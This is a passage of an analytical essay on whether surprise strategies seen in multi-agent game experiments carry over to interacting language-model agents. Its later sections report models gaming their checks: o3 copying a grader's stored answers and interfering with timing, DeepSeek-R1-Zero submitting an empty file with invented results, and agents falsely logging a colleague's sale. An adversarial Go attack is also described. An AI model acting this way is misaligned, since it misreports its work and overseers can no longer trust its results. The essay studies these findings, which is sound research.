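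Their remedy, other-play, prevents the agents from agreeing on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that relies on a particular colour therefore stops working. For each method in the table, the researchers trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and paired them with one another. The last column shows the result of applying Lanctot and colleagues' formula to the scores.

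| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with a stranger | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| Self-play, plus learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| Other-play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The four methods look identical when their agents are scored only with the partners they trained with, so a developer who ran only that test would not have learned that one method produced agents almost useless with anyone else. Hu and colleagues examined the self-play agents' behaviour and found one that used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", paired with another that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

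Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with two of the bots. The people averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in their random seed, so its good performance with separately trained bots of the same design evidently did not carry over to people. The trial was small, and they call the results preliminary.

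The Hanabi experiment, from Facebook, used a different learning method and a fully cooperative game but found the same kind of failure as the laser tag experiment, so it serves as an inexact replication. Three years later, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* still described coordination with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi as difficult.

### One Go attack, several programs

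Wang and colleagues trained a Go adversary against KataGo alone. It learned to capture rings of KataGo's stones and won more than 97% of their games. Without retraining, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

That success rate is low, but a player of the adversary's strength should have won no games, since human amateurs can beat it and even the best human players almost never beat those programs. The test was also hard for the adversary because it plans ahead by simulating KataGo's replies, and the other programs kept making moves it had not predicted.

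The attack carried over unevenly even between versions of KataGo. An adversary trained against the latest network also beat one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not an even earlier one. An attack on that earliest version did not work well on the later ones. Wang and colleagues infer that different versions have weaknesses of their own.

The team's Go expert did much better playing the ring attack by hand. He beat Leela Zero at a setting that even top professionals normally can't beat. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a customised KataGo unconnected to the researchers, and won again after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other players have since reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

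So the weakness was widespread, but the adversary's way of exploiting it suited only KataGo. The expert understood the idea and could adjust it when a program replied differently. Experiments that copy a trained agent unchanged into a new setting therefore understate how far a strategy can spread once somebody can understand and adapt it. A sceptic can fairly reply that a shared flaw is not very surprising among programs that play the same game and were trained in similar ways, and that a language-model agent sorting invoices has neither in common with KataGo.

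### Agents trained on many games

The hide-and-seek agents had learned one game. DeepMind later trained agents on many games in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). A task in XLand combines a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for each player. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. The agent is told its own goal at the start, but not the other players' goals.

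After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including every one that people could do. All the test tasks were new to it, and they included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a low bar, because a single moment of success in a two-minute episode is enough. The agent's average score on a set of tasks that the researchers wrote by hand is more informative, and it was still good, at 585 out of a possible 900.

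Further training on a new task also helped the XLand agents far more than it had helped the hide-and-seek agents. According to Stooke and colleagues, about 30 minutes of it could improve performance drastically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. The XLand agents brought general habits to new tasks. They tried things out until the goal was met, looked for another player to see what that player was doing, and tagged anyone holding an object they needed. These habits are less clever than box surfing, and Stooke and colleagues describe them as generally applicable rather than optimal for any one task.

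Breadth probably helps because a general skill and a narrow habit can earn the same reward in a single game with a single partner, so training there doesn't favour the general skill. Once the games or partners vary, the narrow habit often stops earning that reward. Other-play deliberately adds this variation by shuffling the colours, and the mixture of policies in laser tag adds it by changing the other player.

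Variety in training has to be of the right kind, though. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of Hanabi agents, but this did not produce agents that played well with strangers. They point out that population training was bound to fail in the lever game. A group can settle on an arbitrary lever just as a pair can. In XLand, a large supply of tasks was not enough by itself either. The training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. When the researchers removed this selection and two other aids to early learning, the agent learned nothing useful.

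XLand also differed from hide-and-seek in too many ways to credit its better result to breadth alone. Its test tasks used the same controls, physics and objects as its training tasks, so the agent was never tested outside that environment. Laser tag gives cleaner evidence because the map and the basic learning method stayed the same while the range of practice partners grew. Breadth probably matters, but we can't tell from the XLand scores how much.

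### What survives of skill, strategy and pattern

Skill carried over weakly after narrow training and fairly well after broad training, as long as the new task belonged to the same simulated world. No skill passes directly from a hide-and-seek agent to a language model, since the two share no weights. The results are more useful for predicting what happens if a developer trains language-model agents together. Agents that practise one task with the same partners may well do excellently in testing but badly with anyone else. Training with more varied partners should help their abilities carry over.

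Strategies carried over less well. Exact sequences of moves seldom worked against a new opponent, and strategic ideas worked only when the new opponent had the same weakness.

Most of these experiments did not test transfer of pattern. They moved a trained agent into a new setting, whereas the pattern claim concerns agents that adapt to one another in the new setting from the start. The Hanabi runs come closer to a test. Separate runs produced private codes that did not match, so no strategy carried over between them, but the agents developed codes each time for the same reason, because a partner who was also learning made them useful. In another example, Baker and colleagues trained agents from scratch in a simpler version of hide-and-seek, where nobody could lock a ramp. The hiders dealt with the ramp by dragging it into their room before they blocked the doors.

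Neither example fully meets the conditions for transfer of pattern. Both come from games. Researchers also knew already that Hanabi partners develop codes, even if nobody could have listed the particular ones, and hiding the ramp is a fairly obvious alternative to locking it.

Language models may have less trouble coordinating with unfamiliar partners than these agents do, because copies of one model share their weights. Two copies facing the ten levers would probably lean towards the same one, even if they had never practised together. The hide-and-seek agents also shared a single network. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, all six stages still appeared but took more experience. Copies of a language model differ from partners trained in the same run, though, because they may never have adapted to each other, and two copies with different instructions and memories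 can behave quite differently. Agents from two different companies are strangers, apart from whatever both have absorbed from human writing. A company's own agents may therefore settle on a shared convention more easily than agents from rival companies would, including a convention that nobody at the company intended.

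## Checking whether deployed language-model agents adapt to one another

The tests in games did not settle the claim that agents adapting to each other in a new setting will produce new strategies of their own. That claim can apply to deployed language-model agents only if they adapt to each other.

The strongest argument that these surprises carry over starts from hide-and-seek, where the rules, physics and reward never changed. On this view, opponents that kept learning were enough to keep producing new strategies. Language-model agents can write programs and compose any sentence, so they have vastly more possible moves than a hide-and-seek agent pushing a box. If they also keep adjusting to one another, developers should expect strategies that nobody listed in advance, perhaps more of them than the games produced.

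Most of the doubt concerns that last "if".

### How other learners move the target

The parameters that determine agent i's behaviour, such as the weights of its network, are denoted θ_i, and those of all the other agents θ_-i. Agent i's expected reward, J_i(θ_i, θ_-i), depends on both, and learning means looking for the θ_i that makes it largest. A lone learner maximises a fixed function J(θ), but in a group, every change in θ_-i can change the function of θ_i that agent i is trying to maximise.

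For small changes, the change in its reward has two parts:

ΔJ_i ≈ (∂J_i/∂θ_i) Δθ_i + (∂J_i/∂θ_-i) Δθ_-i.

The first comes from agent i's own learning and the second from everyone else's. When agent i reaches a local maximum of J_i, ∂J_i/∂θ_i is zero and the agent stops learning. It starts again only if the other agents' changes make this gradient nonzero, which requires the mixed derivative ∂²J_i/∂θ_i∂θ_-i to differ from zero. In the garden example, Ana scores with probability q + p(1 − 2q), so this derivative is −2, and any change in where Ben dives changes how much she gains by favouring one side. By contrast, two children picking apples from the same tree each get fewer apples because of the other, but both should keep picking. So agents can affect each other's reward a great deal without giving each other anything new to learn.

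Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which a player's best strategy changes as the other player adapts. Ana and Ben each show a coin. Ben wins a penny from Ana if the faces match, and she wins one from him if they differ. If Ana shows heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, her expected winnings per game are −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). Suppose Ana starts with a slight preference for heads and Ben has no preference. They then take turns switching to whatever works best against the other's current habit.

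| Step | Who changes | Ana shows heads | Ben shows heads | Ana's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | Ben | 60% | 100% | −0.2 |
| 2 | Ana | 0% | 100% | +1 |
| 3 | Ben | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| 4 | Ana | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| 5 | Ben | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| 6 | Ana | 0% | 100% | +1 |

Neither child experiments, and the rules and stakes stay the same. Ana still goes from a mild preference for heads to always showing tails, which would have gained her nothing at the start. If Ben had been unable to change after step 1, she would have changed once and then won a penny in every game. All her later changes happen because he responds to her. But neither child gets better at the game. Ana's winnings average zero over steps 2 to 5, and at step 6 they are both back where they were at step 2.

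Leibo and colleagues call this process exploration by exploitation. The agent does the best thing it knows, and it reaches new behaviour because what works best has changed. They argue that innovations can start this way. Useful complex behaviour hardly ever appears by chance, and an agent with a good simple behaviour has little reason to look further until others adapt and that behaviour stops working well. The agent then has to learn both which strategy suits the new situation and how to carry it out as a sequence of small actions. In matching pennies, a player only has to turn over a coin, so the pair soon returns to earlier strategies. Getting into a fort after the hiders have locked the ramps away takes a long sequence of movements, and learning that sequence can produce a new skill.

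Their manifesto offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that new challenges may stop coming. One reason it gives is that if learners forget old strategies, abandoned ones start to work again and the sequence repeats. Successful self-play programs therefore generally practise against a large and varied set of past versions. This matters a lot for language models, because an agent that begins every run with an empty memory has forgotten everything it met in earlier runs.

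### Four places where adaptation could occur

For a language-model agent, θ_i has to cover more than the weights, because the model's behavior depends on its input text as well. People also decide which models and prompts stay in use. The table lists where a response to other agents could build up.

| Where the change happens | What plays the part of reward | Does the counterpart adapt? | How fast | Does the change persist? |
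|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights, when a developer trains agents together | A score that the developer computes for each agent or for the team | Yes, if the developer trains it too | Over many training updates | Yes, in every copy of the model |
| In the model's input, during a run | The goal in its instructions, plus signs of progress such as an accepted offer | Yes, if it reads and responds | From one message to the next | Only if something saves it |
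| In notes, code and memory that outlast a run | Whatever leads an agent or a person to keep an entry | Yes, if the other side also keeps records | From one run to the next | Until somebody edits or deletes the file |
| In what developers and users choose to keep | Accepted work, sales, test scores | Often, because users and rival firms respond | Weeks or months | Yes, if the next model or product keeps it |

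### Training agents together

Joint training is the closest of these to what happened in the games. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, has described the company's work on it in interviews. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (June 2025), he said that his team was interested in both cooperation and competition between agents, and that language models did not yet have the self-play that had taken the Go program AlphaGo far beyond human players. He made the same point in a lecture that October, according to Huang's notes, *Lecture 06* (2025).

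By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its practice and sometimes trained its models in environments with other agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which drew on several of Brown's interviews. OpenAI gave the models tools to message each other and encouraged them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this cooperation very difficult to train. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

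So language-model agents do sometimes train together. The newsletter does not specify how much of the training works this way or how OpenAI calculates the reward, and it mentions no opposing teams. Brown's own comparison with games suggests an important difference. In a Chinese version of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by 程 (2026), *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*, he explains that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, always faced an opponent of its own strength. Developers instead set a language model problems, at least in the methods companies have made public, and it learns nothing from one it can solve in a second.

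If OpenAI's joint training is mainly cooperative, its agents have partners that change but perhaps no opponents that adapt to counter them. I expect this to produce shared conventions, like the private codes in Hanabi, more readily than the measures and countermeasures of hide-and-seek. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation can also create new challenges, because a group can cause problems for its own members. If all the agents run on one model, each update changes the learner and its partners together, as in self-play.

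Training with several agents can also be one-sided. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, trained its Fugu models to assign work to other models. According to The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, these workers include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which belong to other companies. Fugu learned which worker to choose for each task, but Sakana could not update those workers' weights. In the notation above, θ_-i stayed fixed for them, so Fugu faced much the same problem as the adversary that trained against a frozen runner.

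### Adapting within a run

Brown told Patel that many multi-agent systems have a coordinator that assigns tasks to subagents, which usually cannot talk to each other even when their tasks are similar. A subagent that doesn't understand its task can only return a question or guess. OpenAI gives its agents less structure and a simple tool that lets them write a message into another agent's input at any time. According to 程, Brown remembered an exchange in which two agents had reached different answers. They questioned each other's reasoning until they agreed, and one told the rest of the group that it had changed its answer.

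That is mutual adaptation, and it does not require changing the weights. But both agents had the same goal, to answer correctly, so once they agreed, neither had a reason to change its answer again.

Anthropic's Project Deal is a better example of agents with conflicting interests. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes an internal market for used goods in which 69 employees each had an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted adverts and made offers and counteroffers without consulting anyone at each step. In the round that counted, they closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Counting both buyer and seller, the average agent closed between five and six deals, at about $22 each. The agents responded to each other's offers, but with so few small deals, they had little chance to exhaust ordinary bargaining strategies.

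An agent with fixed weights can still adapt, because a fixed rule can respond to what others do. Suppose Ana and Ben play matching pennies, and Ana wins when the coins differ. Ben always shows the face that Ana showed in the previous game, so his moves depend on hers even though his rule never changes. Ana can win every game after the first by alternating heads and tails, and once she finds this strategy, she can't improve on it.

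A language model is a much more complex rule than Ben's, and within one run it may well do things its counterpart has never seen. But if nothing carries over between runs, it starts each one from the same place. A counterpart that remembers earlier runs, or trains on them, can then treat the model as part of the environment, as the Go adversary treated KataGo. In-context adaptation can therefore produce a sequence of new problems only within a single run.

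How much this limits the agents depends on how long a run lasts. In *Noam Brown* (2026), the original interview, Patel describes a system of 10,000 agents that OpenAI said had solved a famous mathematical problem. The system used 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, over 88 hours. That is an average of 13 million per agent, enough for a great many exchanges.

### Notes, code and memory

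Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* explains that agents currently keep learning after release mainly through stored notes. These often work badly, for example when an old and irrelevant detail turns up at the end of an answer. Some products also let agents share records with one another. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that lets teams of agents exchange messages and share a task list, though Exame notes that it is off by default. Fugu-Ultra, the larger of Sakana's two models, can give its agents a shared memory that shows which tools the others have used.

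Two agents could use written records to adapt to each other over many negotiations. For example, a company's purchasing agent might record that a supplier's agent lowers its price after a second refusal. Later copies of the purchasing agent read the note and always refuse twice. The supplier's agent then records that this customer refuses twice and begins asking for a higher price. Each side has changed the other's best move without any change to either model's weights, and the records carry these adaptations into the next negotiation.

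I made this example up. The Claude Code and Fugu features share records within a team with one task, so the agents have much less reason to outmanoeuvre each other. Notes also have no reliable equivalent of reward. An agent may record a coincidence, and unless somebody compares the notes with the results, later copies may keep refusing twice long after doing so has stopped helping. Code is a little better, because programmers tend to keep a script that passes its tests and remove one that fails.

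### What developers and users keep

Agents can change in response to others even if no agent learns anything, because people choose which versions to keep. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* (2025), a set of self-described rough notes, explains how a firm could do this with a coding tool built on another company's model. A user goes back and forth with the tool ten or more times before accepting a piece of code. The firm can then train its own model, rewarding output that resembles the accepted version and penalising the kinds of output users kept rejecting.

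Larger developers also learn from how people use their systems. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI needed real-world feedback to develop its technology further. The Batch lists data from users among the material OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6.

The users who provide this feedback also adapt, since they learn what a tool gets wrong and change their requests. Rival firms can too. If two companies each keep whichever bargaining prompt got better prices last month, their agents will end up in an arms race even though no agent remembers the previous round. The theory allows for this, since Leibo and colleagues write about "adaptive units", a term that covers evolving species and whole societies as well as RL agents.

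This kind of adaptation is slow, and its effects are hard to trace. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, asks what would happen to learning on the fly when the model resets every two months. At that pace, a developer could respond with a new model about six times a year, although each response can involve a whole training run and prompts can change much sooner. A new model also differs from the old one for many reasons unrelated to other agents, so a developer who sees an unfamiliar strategy after an update would find it hard to tell whether it was a response to rivals.

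### What companies are selling

Launching subagents is now an ordinary product feature. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in mid-2026, has an "ultra" mode in which it creates several subagents, gives each of them part of a task and coordinates the work. Brown said that the default is four, which roughly halves the time for twice the cost, and that OpenAI's systematic tests went no higher than 16. 林 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* that OpenAI moved multi-agent work from research into its main product line on 29 September and now sells teams of agents that divide up work and collaborate.

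None of this means that different people's agents are adapting to each other. OpenAI's personal assistants, called Dots, cannot yet communicate directly with each other. Samir Ahmed, their technical lead, said at a press conference on 1 December 2026 that the company wanted them to but was not actively working on it.

Joint training will probably spread if it proves worthwhile, and the evidence on that is mixed. Brown said he would not give the multi-agent approach even 10% of the credit for OpenAI's mathematical result, because most of the credit belonged to the underlying model. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest gain came between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains after that. The main benefit of a larger group was speed. But the newsletter also cites a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California,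 Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on certain tests than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and only the team finished one of the tasks.

### Where the premise fails

A sceptic could reply that most deployed agents do not train as they interact, as the agents in the games did. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes the separation between training a model and using it as characteristic of machine learning. In hide-and-seek, every match was training while the strategies were emerging. Many language-model agents have frozen weights, work for a few minutes and leave nothing behind that another agent will read. Agents that work for different people also lack a common score like the plus or minus one of hide-and-seek.

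Many deployments use frozen weights and short runs, and for those the argument that surprises carry over from game-playing agents fails. If a coordinator sends out four subagents that cannot communicate with one another, they hardly adapt to each other, and adding more such subagents doesn't change that. But frozen weights are a weak objection when a run lasts for days or when agents write notes for their successors.

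The lack of a common score is a weaker objection, because the definition gives each agent its own reward, J_i. For the argument to hold, something must keep moving each agent's behaviour towards a higher J_i. In joint training, an algorithm does this at every update. For an agent selling a snowboard, the only equivalent is an instruction to get a good price, which stops affecting the agent's behaviour after the sale unless somebody saves the result.

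Pathways AI classifies groups of agents by how many people instruct them and how many companies built them, which helps show where pressure to adapt might come from. Agents from one company with one task may have trained together, but they have little reason to work against each other. Agents instructed by several people may have conflicting goals. Agents from different companies are the least likely to have trained together, but each company can retrain its own agents in response to the others. Pathways AI predicts much more complex behaviour from such mixed groups. The agents in the Hugging Face attack all came from one company, and Pathways AI gives multi-agent training as a likely reason for their coherence.

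To test whether agents in a particular system develop new strategies by adapting to one another, a developer can run an agent many times against a counterpart that keeps its notes and receives updates, then the same number of times against one that the developer resets to its original state after every run. If new strategies keep appearing equally often in both cases, the counterpart's adaptation between runs is not causing them.

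## Weighing the differences in environment, reward and prior knowledge

Even when language-model agents adapt to one another, they act in a different kind of environment from the hide-and-seek agents, earn reward differently and start with far more knowledge. A sceptic can argue that any one of these differences is enough to stop the surprises from carrying over.

### Narrow worlds

Box surfing was one of the tricks that depended on the simulator. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that fled the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. None of these tricks has an equivalent in an office.

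But office software also has flaws. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models ordinary computer work and recorded which shortcuts they took. One task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 listed the folder's contents, found the grading software's answer file, and copied out the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. Instead, it read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and handed in an empty file with invented results.

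Agents can also find such openings outside programming tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by logging a colleague's sale as its own. In another, a customer service agent can send its feedback link to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. Every leading model tested used the opening at least some of the time in most of the settings.

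Language-model agents also have far more actions to combine than hide-and-seek agents did, and they work with systems that were not designed as closed games. Because these games are so narrow, we may underestimate the problem if we judge it from them.

That reply is plausible, but a larger world also contains more honest ways to do well, and an agent that succeeds honestly has less reason to look for a flaw. People can also repair flaws. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. This resembles the hiders locking away the ramps in hide-and-seek. Thaman did not go on to train the models against the stricter set-up, so the result covers only the first countermeasure. He expects such repairs to help less as models improve.

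Narrowness is therefore a strong reason to doubt that strategies transfer, but only a weak reason to doubt that the pattern does. The office experiments don't establish that the pattern transfers, because each model worked alone. They show that there are plenty of flaws for deployed agents to find, but not that adapting to other agents leads them to find new ones.

### Simple rewards

The hide-and-seek reward depended only on who could see whom, so the hiders earned the same reward for any trick that kept them out of sight. Developers train language models on a wider range of signals. In RL from human feedback, for example, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Someone who reads an answer may object to how the model reached it, so this reward can reflect the method as well as the result, unlike a win-or-lose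 score.

But developers now also use RL on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes this move towards automatic checks and warns that models can exploit badly designed ones. Researchers usually call such exploits reward hacking.

An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a poor checker can reward many wrong answers. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table, to produce a 12-digit answer. Every digit in the answer is a 1 or a 2, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible answers, and only one is correct. The checker tests only the last pair, which leaves the other ten digits free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers earn full reward and 1,023 of them are wrong. The training method compares the answers within a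 group, and the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. A model that always gets the last pair right therefore gets no training signal for the other five.

By 2025, leading models were exploiting much more complicated checks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives several examples from o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found and returned the correct answer the scoring software had already stored. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. Models are not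 rewarded for their scores on METR's tests, so METR treats the cheating as a sign of what had earned reward in training.

The problem persisted a year later. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

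Comparisons between related models suggest that RL contributes to this. Thaman tested two DeepSeek models that share the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, used an exploit in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which went straight to RL, did so in 13.9%. Each model apparently had about 275 scored runs, so these rates correspond to roughly 2 and 38 exploits. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not claim that RL alone explains the gap. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after RL for reasoning, and the rate of exploits rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. A larger increase in coding would be expected if the models learned to use exploits from automatically checked code, but the researchers did not test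 that explanation directly.

Thaman's results also partly support the sceptic. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with RL as part of a broader programme for safety and helpfulness, and neither model used any exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions, where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. A rise that small could be chance for either model alone, but none of the 13 models used fewer exploits on the harder versions. Mixed training signals seem to prevent most exploits when honest work is manageable, and to work somewhat less well when it is not.

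Replacing the simple check with a judge that reads the whole answer can help with the problem, but whether it does depends heavily on how the developer builds the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model learned to write stories using a model's assessments as its reward. Under one training method, the repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 and stray symbols appeared in the stories. Under another method, which compared stories in pairs and used a curriculum, the score fell to 7.5.

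The difference in reward is thus one of degree, and it varies between developers. It matters mainly for transfer of pattern, because a simple score pushes agents harder towards whatever earns it. But reward hacking is now so well known that another agent tampering with its tests would hardly be a surprise, and any careful tester would already check for it.

### Prior knowledge

The hide-and-seek agents started from random weights and needed hundreds of millions of episodes to learn box surfing. A language model is trained on text about quotas, audits and cheating before its first task, which could either make its behaviour more predictable or make it go wrong sooner.

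A language-model agent could be more predictable because a model trained on human writing will probably try things that people have tried. An experienced office manager could have listed both claiming a colleague's sale and inventing test results as old tricks. If agents mostly draw on what people have already written about, a good list will contain most of their strategies, and few of those strategies will meet the first condition for transfer of pattern. This is the sceptic's best argument from prior knowledge. It presumably weakens as developers do more RL, because RL rewards whatever works, even if no one has written about it.

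Knowing what people want is evidently not enough to keep a model from using exploits. METR contrasts o3 with an earlier agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip matched what the user intended, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference.

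Prior knowledge can also remove the need for a long search. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small grid games, designed in 2017 to test RL agents, into text. In one game, Boat Race, the agent is meant to go round a track and earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. It can also earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. GPT-5-mini had no training on the game and no description of the goal or the reward, yet after 36 moves it was stuck going back and forth over one arrow. It mentioned this in its written reasoning but continued. The loop was not inevitable, since another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps as intended.

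Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the games with RL. In Boat Race, models of every size found the loop immediately and never learned to complete laps. In another game, where a shortcut went unpunished whenever the supervisor was away, prompting the model to explore only delayed its settling on the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to the models' initial competence, because a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward and never tries anything else.

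That explanation is only partly convincing for Boat Race, and the supervisor game is better evidence for it. In Boat Race, the two largest models earned about 22 points from the loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 from completing laps. With so little to gain from switching, even a model that explored thoroughly might have stayed with the loop.

If Çağatan and Zhao are right, language-model agents should find simple exploits much sooner than game agents did, but may miss those that require a long series of unrewarded steps. Box surfing was one of these, because the seeker gained nothing until it reached the fort. In hide-and-seek, though, opponents kept defeating strategies that had worked before, whereas nothing in Boat Race adapts to the agent, so the loop keeps earning reward indefinitely. An opponent that learned to block the arrow might force the model to look for other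 strategies, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test this, and they have not yet shown that their results carry over to agents that use tools.

For testers, the main consequence is that the long wait before box surfing appeared is a poor guide to how long a surprise will take among language models, since they may reach an obvious exploit in a few dozen moves. A more elaborate exploit could still appear after months in which nobody has seen one.

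### What zero-sum theory guarantees

Much of the success of self-play in games rests on a property that most business dealings lack. Take a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Let A be the table of player 1's winnings, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose each option. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = v.

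The left side is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 does. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. By the theorem, both sides equal the same number, v, called the value of the game. In matching pennies v is zero, and a player who shows heads half the time at random can't do worse than that on average against anyone.

This gives self-play a sensible target, and with suitable learning methods self-play approaches it, though sometimes only on average. When Ana and Ben took turns responding to each other's habits in matching pennies, neither settled on a fixed strategy, but over a full cycle (steps 2 to 5) each showed heads exactly half the time. In a game as large as Go, programs only get close to the target, which is how KataGo could be superhuman and still misjudge rings of stones.

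A general-sum game has no such guarantee. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to build a treehouse or pick blackberries. Building the treehouse takes both of them, but either can pick blackberries alone. Each cell lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben builds | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana builds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana picks** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Ben builds with probability q, Ana can expect 4q from building and 3 from picking. She should build only if 4q > 3, so q must be above 75%. If they learn by self-play and both start by choosing at random, building is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, less than 3, so both learn to pick blackberries and get 3 each. If both had started by building 80% of the time, building would have been worth 3.2, and they would have learned to build and got 4 each.

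Both outcomes are stable, and self-play can end in the worse one. Picking blackberries also guarantees Ana more than any other choice does, so they miss out on the treehouse by playing safe.

Noam Brown made a related argument in Latent Space's 2025 interview, where he cautioned against assuming from AlphaGo that language models only need to play against each other to become superhuman. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can beat on average. In other settings, such a defensive strategy may not be worth having. He had learned this from Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which the approach that had worked for poker failed and his program had to adapt to the other players. Brown said only that self-play beyond Go and chess would not be as easy as it was in AlphaGo. The phrase "breaks down" appears in the interview's chapter list, but he withdrew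 it almost as soon as he had used it.

In his example from mathematics, one model could set problems and earn reward when a second model failed to solve them. The first might then ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which language models found hard but which would teach them nothing interesting.

Brown's argument is a good reason not to expect agents that train against each other to become superhuman negotiators the way Go programs became superhuman players. But it does not imply that the agents will do what their designers planned. The 30-digit multiplication is itself an exploit, and when a game has several stable outcomes, even designers who know every rule and payoff may be unable to predict which one the agents will reach.

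However, an unplanned outcome isn't always an inventive one. Nobody who has looked at the table would be surprised to see two children picking blackberries. The lack of a guarantee means that patterns could transfer, but it is not evidence that agents will invent anything.

### Readable reasoning

Researchers had to watch the hide-and-seek agents to see what they were doing, because the agents' networks produced only movements. Language-model agents write messages to each other, and many also write out their reasoning before they act. A developer can read both and may learn of an unexpected strategy before it succeeds. Being able to read this text could make the same surprise much less dangerous, but it does not make agents any less likely to find such a strategy, so it affects none of the three kinds of transfer.

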